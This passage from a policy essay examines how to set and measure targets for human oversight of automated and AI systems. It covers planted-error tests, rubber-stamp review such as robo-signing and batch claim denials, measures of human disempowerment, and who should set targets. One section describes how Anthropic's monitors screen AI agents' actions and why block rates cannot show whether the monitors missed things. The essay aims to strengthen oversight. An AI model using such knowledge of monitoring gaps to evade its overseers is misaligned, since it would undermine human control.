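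A provider could also run the test once with its own staff. This would show whether people can oversee the system, but not whether the agency's officials do. Comparing the provider's results with the agency's would help assign responsibility. If the provider's testers catch 90 percent of the errors and the agency's officials catch 60 percent, the likely cause of the gap is the agency's training or workload. If both groups catch 60 percent, the system's design is probably at fault.

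Small organisations would struggle to reach 400 errors. A town with three officials would have to show each of them more than 130. It could use 100 errors in total, but the officials would then have to catch at least 88 to show that they met an 80 percent minimum. A regulator could combine results from many towns, although a good combined result wouldn't prove much about any one town.

### Does context rule out a number?

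The main argument against any number is that good oversight depends on the situation. Article 14 requires measures that fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing a self-driving vehicle takes sustained attention, while overseeing hiring or credit scoring may take training in ethical reasoning. Public bodies may also need stricter oversight than private companies. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft standard as not specific to any sector, so the standard has to cover all these cases. A single minimum of 80 percent could be dangerously low for insulin doses and a waste of money for routine renewals.

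As with weapons, this rules out a single number for all systems, but the standard could instead require each provider to name the harm, state a minimum catch rate and a limit on false alarms, and publish the results with uncertainty intervals. Providers would be tempted to choose low minimums, but regulators could compare systems with the same use and ask why one company considers 60 percent enough when its competitors promise 85.

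The objection is stronger where people disagree about what counts as an error. Everyone accepts that a refusal based on the wrong income is wrong, so the agency can insert one as a test, but it can't do this with an "unfair" refusal if fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Inserted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake someone has thought of, and new software may fail in new ways. For those cases the agency would still need checklists, appeals and officials with enough time to notice something odd.

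## What happens when the rate of human review becomes the goal?

An organisation that has to prove it keeps people in charge will be tempted to report its review rate instead of the share of mistakes its reviewers catch. It can get the review rate by counting signatures, while measuring the catch rate takes hundreds of test files and someone who knows the right answers. Once the review rate is the goal, it can stay at 100 percent while reviewers catch fewer and fewer mistakes.

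### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England. Goodhart was writing about economic policy, where a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. According to a University of Cambridge web page, this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank limits one kind of money, they can switch to another. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes the more general version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

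Before anyone sets a target, the share of files that officials open is fair evidence of how much judgment they exercise, because they have little reason to open a file except to read it. A target of 100 percent gives them another reason, which is to meet the target. A file they open and sign without reading then counts the same as one they study for an hour.

AI adds to the pressure. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that producing one more automated output may take few resources, while holding someone accountable for it generally requires attention to the particular case. Organisations respond by adding a human reviewer, which preserves the appearance of responsibility.

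### Ten reviewers and 20,000 cases

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day. With 1,000 cases a day, they can spend nearly five minutes on each. The office then buys faster software, and the number of cases rises to 20,000 a day, but it hires no more reviewers. They now have about 14 seconds for each case. A person still looks at every case, so the review rate is still 100 percent.

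Suppose also that 5 percent of the software's outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors when they have 288 seconds per case but only 10 percent when they have 14. The office could keep reviewing all 20,000 cases, or it could pick 1,000 and spend 288 seconds on each. The riskiest 1,000 might contain half of the errors.

| What the office reviews | Time per case | Review rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
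|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1,000 cases | 288 seconds | 100% | 35 of 50 | 15 |
| All of 20,000 cases | 14 seconds | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 900 |
| The riskiest 1,000 of 20,000 | 288 seconds | 5% | 350 of 1,000 | 650 |
| A random 1,000 of 20,000 | 288 seconds | 5% | 35 of 1,000 | 965 |

Reviewing the riskiest cases lets 250 fewer errors through than reviewing everything, but a target for the review rate would rule it out.

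These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the answer. If rushed reviewers still caught more than 35 percent of the errors, reviewing everything would be better. The office also has to know which cases are risky, because selective review catches more errors only if the chosen 5 percent of cases contain more than a seventh of them, and a random 5 percent would not. The office should also spend some of its time on a random sample of the other 19,000 cases, which nobody would otherwise see, in case the software starts making mistakes in cases it rates as safe.

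### Where people signed without checking

The same thing can happen without any AI. In many US states, a lender that wants to seize a home over unpaid debt must give the court a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, and some employees signed thousands of these documents a month, a practice that became known as "robo-signing". Jeffrey Stephan of the mortgage company GMAC testified in 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica. Neither he nor his team verified the information. By the ABA Journal's calculation, signing 10,000 a month would leave him 1.5 minutes for each, even if he worked 250 hours that month. An employee of another bank testified that she spent no more than 30 seconds on each.

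US regulators then examined 14 companies with more than two thirds of the mortgage-servicing market. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) found that signers often had not checked the documents and that most of the companies had too few staff. It also reported an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines". But in the roughly 2,800 files the examiners read, the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the right to foreclose. Only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy.

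So most of the unread documents in the sample probably supported a valid claim. This is little evidence that the signatures worked as a check, because a signer who reads nothing approves a wrongful foreclosure as readily as a valid one. The regulators also warned that they had read too few files to estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful.

Health insurance is a more automated example. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and flag mismatches. Former employees said that the company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

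Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 24,000 hours at 288 seconds per claim. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors could use it to reject claims unexamined, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

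The most serious allegations concern the war in Gaza. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. According to the sources, the army had checked several hundred of the system's choices by hand and knew that about 10 percent were wrong. Checking only that the target was male would have missed most of these errors, because it would pass a male civil defence worker who had been marked because of his phone contacts. A senior officer also described constant pressure to supply more targets.

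The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that a human analyst always identifies the target, an authorised officer approves it and a commander decides whether to strike. Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts, according to Meyer (2024) in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully assess those accounts without access to the military's systems. The IDF's description of its procedures can't settle the dispute, because Abraham's sources were describing what officers did in practice. Records of how long each approval took would be better evidence.

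### Would the law notice?

Many rules on human oversight would accept a review that catches nothing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An organisation can escape such a rule by adding someone who approves everything.
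- Fourteen stress that a person can use discretion and overrule the algorithm, which doesn't mean that anyone will do so correctly.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines it precisely.

Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

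Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used software for six years to sort more than 12,000 people by their risk of reoffending. In *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, Pan says that officers followed the software's recommendations although it was right only 53.8 percent of the time. Random guessing among the software's three categories would be right about a third of the time, so Pan's comparison to a coin flip is a little unfair. The software was still wrong often enough that attentive officers should have disagreed with it regularly.

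### Do people defer even when they have time?

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to form their own view. Pan describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 percent to 45.5 percent among those who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

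Pan also cites a 2024 Harvard Business School study of 228 evaluators. Those who saw AI recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with them than a control group, and a written rationale added another 5 points. These figures alone don't establish Pan's conclusion that better explanations made oversight worse, because agreeing with good advice is an improvement. The mammogram study is stronger evidence because it measured what people did when the advice was wrong.

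*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports more recent experiments in which people came to rely more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this also happens in workplaces, an office that tests its reviewers only in their first month will overestimate how well they perform after a year.

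### Why not count overrides?

An override rate at least requires reviewers to do something other than approve. But it combines the quality of the software with the quality of the review. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject, the override rate is

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose one office has software that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and its reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors and reject 0.1 percent of the correct outputs. Another has software that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its reviewers catch 10 percent of the errors and reject no correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 1 percent. Over 20,000 cases, the first office misses 20 errors and the second misses 1,800.

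According to Green, an EU data protection working party and the UK's privacy regulator advise that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could easily turn this advice into a quota for disagreeing with the algorithm.

In the office with 20,000 cases, reviewers who catch 100 errors and reject nothing else have an override rate of 0.5 percent. To reach a quota of 5 percent, they need another 900 overrides. If they choose these at random, they will fix about 41 more errors and overturn about 859 correct decisions. The office would then send out 1,718 wrong decisions a day, compared with 1,000 if it had no reviewers.

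Real reviewers wouldn't choose at random, but their choices can still do harm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrule algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates. Green adds that if officials trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

### What could an office measure instead?

The catch rate is harder to fake than the review rate, but using it as a target still requires realistic test errors and a limit on false alarms. The office should also repeat the test after months of ordinary use, as Spatola's findings suggest.

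A cap on caseloads deals with the cause of rushed reviews. To give each of 20,000 cases 288 seconds, the office would need 200 reviewers instead of ten. It would have to hire them, process fewer cases or say openly which ones nobody will review. A cap makes careful review possible but doesn't guarantee it. Reviewers can sign a file in ten seconds and leave it open for another 278, so a minimum time per case is as easy to game as a count of signatures.

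Requiring written reasons makes it harder to approve a case without thinking, but only if approvals need them too. Green mentions places that require a written justification and a supervisor's consent for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier for a busy official. Requiring reasons for approvals as well would remove this advantage, but at one minute per case, reasons for 20,000 decisions would take 333 hours a day, and the office has 80. Reviewers under that pressure would probably paste in the software's own explanation. It might work better to have them record a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, which has improved results in some experiments.

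Using several measures together makes each one harder to game:

| Measure | An easy way to meet the target | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Sign files unread | Catch rate |
| Override rate | Overturn decisions at random | A second reviewer who checks the overrides |
| Time per case | Leave files open | Catch rate |
| Catch rate | Reject anything doubtful | False alarm rate |
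| Written reasons | Copy the software's explanation | Reasons written before the recommendation appears |

Using several measures costs more, and it fails if managers average them into one score, because a perfect review rate could then hide a poor catch rate.

None of these measures would detect a bad rule that the software applies correctly. Tech Policy Press uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to outcomes when the important choices came earlier, in the system's design. According to ProPublica, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. A doctor who carefully compared every later claim with the list would have approved the same refusals. The decision to change the list most needed scrutiny, but a count of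 reviewed claims doesn't include it. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to obtain public approval before they use it.

### Does a signature keep someone accountable?

Even a review that catches nothing leaves a named person whom a court can question. Because courts required a sworn signature, lawyers could question Stephan under oath. His testimony set off the mortgage scandal, and the attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation. If software had filed the documents unsigned, nobody would have sworn to anything false, and the practice might have lasted longer.

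A duty to review can also give people grounds to sue. Courthouse News reports that in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna to proceed because of the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Holding a company accountable through the courts is slow. When the parties filed a joint request in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) in August, the trial was set for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the two months that ProPublica examined. The outcome is also uncertain, because patients can struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* explains.

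Green replies that human review shifts the blame to people with little power over the system. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green thinks this would be a problem even if human review worked well, since the people who bought and designed the system could still avoid responsibility.

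Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible as well as the person who signed. After the robo-signing scandal, US regulators took formal action against all 14 companies they had examined. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a case in which a carmaker blamed drivers for not watching the road while its driver-assistance system was on. A federal jury found the company partly liable because its design and marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

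An office can make this easier by recording who set the daily caseload as well as who signed each decision. If a reviewer had only 14 seconds to catch a mistake, an injured claimant's lawyer could then question the manager who set that caseload.

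## Which measures of human influence over society could carry a target?

A benefits agency can test its officials by planting errors and counting how many they notice, but nobody can run that test on a whole economy. Researchers therefore mostly propose indirect measures of human influence over society, such as how much income goes to workers. They rarely suggest a target for these measures, and for some, it is hard to see how anyone could set one.

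### What researchers want to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each of the three systems they discuss:

| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes; spending by AI that nobody supervises |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; AI's ability to persuade people or create new ideologies |
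| State | The complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes |

They would also track links between the systems, such as AI's part in lobbying. They don't give a level that society should reach or keep for any of these measures. One reason may be that, as they admit, nobody has "a compelling positive vision" of how a society could use highly capable AI while people keep meaningful influence. Without a description of that goal, it is hard to calculate how far away society is from it.

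Existing trackers also lack a target. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society, alongside news about gradual disempowerment. Its introduction warns of societies that work efficiently "but no longer for human ends", but gives no figure at which that would be true. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of regular reports on how people use the company's AI model, Claude. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) introduced several new measures, including how much autonomy people give Claude. These measures describe what people do with AI, and readers have to decide for themselves how much autonomy is too much.

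Even comparing with the past is difficult when the technology changes this fast. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) said that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, so it changed its sampling and added a new classifier. If later editions show more delegation, part of the rise may come from the new method. Anthropic could check this by scoring one old sample with both the old and new methods, much as the DHS Program advised countries to report child growth by both the old and new charts during the changeover.

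### Using AI is not the same as losing power

Many of the proposed measures count how much AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that they don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI wrote everyone's code, programmers might still decide what each program should do, and many would welcome the help.

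Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the objection. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A cap on AI's share of the work could therefore most restrict the people who are best at directing AI.

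The effect of automation also depends on which part of a job it removes, and a measure of adoption would not show this. Anthropic considered what would be left of some occupations without the tasks people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket sales and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the fraction of work done by AI does not reflect how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a laboratory's staff lead 100 projects. If AI takes over 26 of them, AI leads 26 percent of the projects and the staff are left with 74. If the staff instead keep all 100 and AI adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have started, AI still leads 26 percent (35 / 135), although the staff have lost none.

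Adding a target would not fix this. With a ceiling of 20 percent, both laboratories would be 6 points over. The second could comply only by cancelling 10 of its extra projects, which would give its staff no more influence than they had. A third laboratory, where people officially lead every project but sign whatever the AI suggests, would be well within the limit. A target would make the measure's fault more harmful, because managers would then have a reason to act on the number.

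A target has one advantage here, which is that whoever proposes 20 percent has to explain why 25 percent would be worse. That is difficult without discussing what people can still direct, correct or stop, so it makes more sense to measure those abilities.

The LessWrong post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job, asking them whether they feel disempowered, or testing how well they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending overseers examples that ought to be flagged and checking whether they flag them, as in the planted-error test. One commenter warns that this would miss failures caused by the institution, such as when staff spot a problem but nobody acts because of worries about legal liability. A test could cover these failures by recording what happened after each flag.

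The post also raises a concern about formal measures that count how many outcomes a person could bring about. Someone with a remote control for the universe would have enormous power by such a measure, but very little in practice if they didn't know what the buttons do.

### How much of a country's income should go to workers?

Labour's share of income has a much longer record than any measure of AI. Wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when workers earn more. If total income grows by 10 percent and pay grows by 5, a 50 percent share drops to 47.7 percent.

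The apparent size of the decline depends on the starting date. In a different official series, which covers businesses outside farming, labor's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts this series from 1947, and its peak came at the end of 1960.

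| Starting point | Share then | Change by the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1960 | 66.2% | 13.4 points down |
| Bottom of the post-war range | 60% | 7.2 points down |
| Most of the period since 2010 | 54–57% | 1.2 to 4.2 points down |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | 0.9 points down |

The post-war range comes from a speech by the Federal Reserve official Barr, who said, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Today's AI can't have caused a decline that began then, though it may be adding to it. Kulveit and colleagues use another dataset, in which labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Someone relying on that series in early 2025 would have seen almost nothing to worry about.

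The OECD set no end value for the labor share in its study of the Sustainable Development Goals, and comparisons with the past or with other countries don't show how much workers should get. The American share of 49.6 percent is a record low for the United States but still higher than the OECD median of 47.6 percent, although the two figures come from different years and may treat self-employed people differently.

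A minimum for labour's share, say 50 percent, would be a poor target for human influence, though a government could still choose one. Employers could meet it by paying executives more. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which labour's share falls towards zero while households live well on investments or state payments. They worry that people would have little say in that future. Even a law that kept labour's share at 60 percent wouldn't restore workers' power to stop production by striking if AI could do their jobs.

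Labour's share of income is useful as a warning. A fast drop would be a reason to check whether governments still depend on taxes from people's work, which is the part of the argument that concerns influence.

### How much AI research should AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does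 most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, dates the earlier figure to March, which would make the rise slightly faster. If the share kept rising at the same rate as from February to August, Claude would lead half of the work by February 2027, though nobody has shown that the trend is linear. AI already collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

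This is a very large change from the past, but there is no obvious target level to compare it with. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way for the public to see what happens inside AI companies. Its introduction says the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, but it doesn't say how far they would shift or where they should stop.

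Anthropic has an "early warning threshold" for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

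As with the ocean's acidity, a small error could change the verdict, but outsiders can't check this verdict. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers. The company plans to give independent evaluators regular access to its internal data, which would help. But a warning threshold for speed doesn't settle how much of the research people should lead.

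A ceiling on that share would be hard to defend anyway, because 26 percent could describe either of the first two laboratories above. A better target would concern whether people can catch what goes wrong. KSL reports that an automated system screens every action Anthropic's AI agents take, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. Like an override rate, that figure can't show whether the agents behaved well or the system missed things. According to IT之家, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent ones to people. Anthropic could plant known faults among the agents' work, set a minimum share of them that must reach a person, and report the result next to the 26 percent.

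### How much involvement do people want?

One way to find a target level is to ask people how much human involvement tasks should have. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Each worker talked about their job in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they knew on a five-level scale of human involvement. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same 844 tasks by how much human involvement each one needed.

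H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They wanted the same amount for 26.9 percent and less for about a quarter. Workers also liked the idea of automating 46.1 percent of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work, but only 17.1 percent in arts, design and media.

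These results partly reflect workers' predictions about what AI can do, not just their wishes, because the survey asked how much collaboration with AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Among workers who voiced concerns about AI, 45 percent didn't trust its accuracy or reliability. A worker with that concern might have chosen H4 in early 2025 and choose H2 now that the models are much better, without caring any less about control.

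What people do may also differ from what they say. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. They didn't necessarily want to give up control, since some may have had a deadline and others may have checked the result carefully afterwards.

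Even a perfect survey would only show what people want. "Most workers want H3" implies "work should be at H3" only if people should get the level they want, which is not always true. An official might prefer to leave disputed refusals to the software because they are unpleasant to handle, while the claimant wants a person to decide. People who have lost most of their influence may also have learned to be content without it, as Nebel's discussion of adaptive preferences suggests.

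The ratings are also hard to apply to a whole society, because each worker rated their own tasks and nobody rated the combined effect of everyone's choices. A million people could each sensibly delegate their paperwork and together produce an economy that none of them would have chosen. Shao and colleagues say that higher levels on their scale are "not inherently better". Their survey is good evidence of where a proposed target would meet resistance, and it could help identify a target that ignores the people who do the work.

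### Sorting the candidates

Few of the proposed measures are suitable for setting a target. A suitable measure changes when people gain or lose the ability to direct, correct or stop something, and changes little otherwise. Someone must also be able to explain why a lower value would be harmful, and some institution must be able to change the value.

| Measure | Best use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that overseers catch and get corrected, in important public systems | Target | Tests the ability to correct; agencies can improve it |
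| AI spending above a set sum that nobody can stop | Target | A limit of zero is easy to state and defend |
| How well people can predict what a rule means for them | Target | Tests understanding directly |
| Labour's share of income | Baseline | No agreed right share; income is not influence |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Baseline | Can rise without people losing anything |
| Share of popular content that people create | Baseline | Depends on what counts as created by a person |
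| Share of government revenue that depends on people's work | Both | A floor matters, but so does the speed of a fall |
| How often policy follows what most citizens want | Both | The past level may already be too low |

The spending limit resembles a rule many companies already have, that employees need a second signature to spend above a certain amount. The exact amount would be a judgement, but a firm could justify it by how much it can afford to lose before anyone notices.

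A government could set a target for how well citizens can predict what the law requires, rather than for how complex laws are, because it could easily meet a target for shorter laws by making them vaguer. It could describe ten situations to a sample of citizens, ask what the law would require in each, and aim for most of them to get most answers right. People could use an AI assistant in the test if they would have one in real life, although they would then depend on whoever controls the assistant.

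A target for human-made content would be hard to define. The LessWrong post says that artists are empowered when they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting today's AI is more like curating. A commenter adds that a piano is also a technology, and that it lets people compose music they could never sing. A quota for human-made songs would have to set a cutoff somewhere between playing a piano and prompting an AI, and it could exclude a musician who used AI to get exactly the sound they wanted. The trend in human-made songs is still worth publishing, since a sudden change would give researchers a reason to ask musicians and listeners what had happened.

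The share of government revenue that comes from ordinary taxpayers would show whether governments still depend on their citizens. Economists could estimate a minimum for this share by checking whether governments in oil-funded states become less responsive as it falls. Until they have an estimate, a steep fall would be a better warning than a drop below a fixed level.

The past is a particularly doubtful standard for judging people's influence over policy. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. A government that kept citizens' influence at that level would pass a comparison with the past, even though most people still had little influence. Perfect agreement with the majority isn't the right target either,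 because majorities sometimes want to take away other people's rights. A country could set a minimum level of agreement for ordinary questions such as taxes and public services, exclude protected rights, and track the trend to see whether AI reduces most people's influence further.

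## Who should set a target for human control?

The people who have to live with a system's mistakes, or their elected representatives, should decide how much human control it needs, and specialists should work out how to provide it. Many countries divide responsibility for inflation in a similar way. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence can choose what to aim for, and might decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence can choose how to reach its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its 1989 law required it to agree its target with the government. A bank ordered to increase the money supply at a set rate would have neither kind.

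Debelle and Fischer wanted politicians to set the central bank's goal because it involves a trade-off. Reducing inflation faster usually deepens a recession, and a central bank that answers to nobody may care too little about that. They compared Germany's Bundesbank, which didn't have to justify itself to the legislature, with the US Federal Reserve, which answers to Congress. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth 3.6 percent of a year's GDP for each point of inflation it removed, while the United States lost 1.8 percent. The evidence is limited, because they found no sign of the trade-off across industrialised countries. But if the trade-off exists, nobody can decide how much output is worth losing to reduce inflation by a point just from knowing how interest rates work.

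### Which part of the target is the goal?

People could disagree about whether human control at the benefits agency is a goal or a means. If parliament only wants to limit wrongful refusals, human review is one way to do that, and the agency could drop it once the software is accurate enough. If parliament also wants people to remain able to correct the software, a minimum catch rate is part of the goal, while caseloads, training and screen design are means. Parliament has to settle this before it delegates, or the agency will settle it and gain goal independence that parliament didn't intend to give it.

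Test design choices that look technical can change how hard a target is to meet, so whoever designs the test helps to set the target, even if parliament chose the required catch rate. Suppose officials catch 98 percent of obvious errors and 62 percent of subtle ones. They would score 80 percent on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 91 percent if four fifths of the test errors were obvious.

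### Experts advise, politicians vote

The UK sets its climate targets with expert advice and a parliamentary vote. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, which recommends a carbon budget, or limit on emissions, for each five-year period. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) says that David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, wanted independent experts to set the targets. The Labour government kept that power for ministers. Smeeton's *Analysis* explains that ministers can set a budget above or below the committee's advice, and that both Houses of Parliament must approve it.

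Parliament has usually set carbon budgets at the level the Climate Change Committee recommended. It adopted the committee's advice on the first five budgets, although it asked for an extra review of one and in 2016 rejected the advice to include international shipping, according to the London School of Economics. In June 2026 Parliament again followed the committee's advice and approved a cut in emissions of about 87 percent from 1990 levels for 2038 to 2042, according to the committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*.

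The government has accepted the committee's wider recommendations much less often. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports that it accepted 23 percent of those made between 2009 and 2020, and only 2 percent in full. The experts have therefore had more influence over the goal than over the means, the opposite of what Debelle and Fischer recommended for central banks. This is likely because a target for 2040 requires little of a minister today, while a new policy can cost money and lose votes immediately. A government could likewise promise that officials will catch 80 percent of wrongful refusals by 2035 without hiring anyone to do it.

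A legal target at least gives outsiders a way to object. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in 2024 it ruled against the revised plan too.

Leaving the decision to politicians makes the target less secure. In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five against. All 85 Conservatives who voted on the latest carbon budget opposed it, although it passed by 329 to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Conservatives now promise to repeal the Act. The Climate Change Committee has also lost some of its standing as a neutral source. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found little evidence that politicians had politicised its analysis. Averchenkova, Machani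 and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, found that in debates from 2023 to 2025, members on the government side mostly used the committee's analysis to defend fossil fuel investment and policy reversals, while the opposition used it to demand more ambition.

Some critics think the committee already has too much power. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee's scope has spread to ever more of the economy. The acceptance rate of 23 percent suggests that ministers have had no trouble ignoring the committee's advice. But the committee may still influence which options ministers consider, which an acceptance rate can't measure.

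### Why do lawmakers leave the level to a committee?

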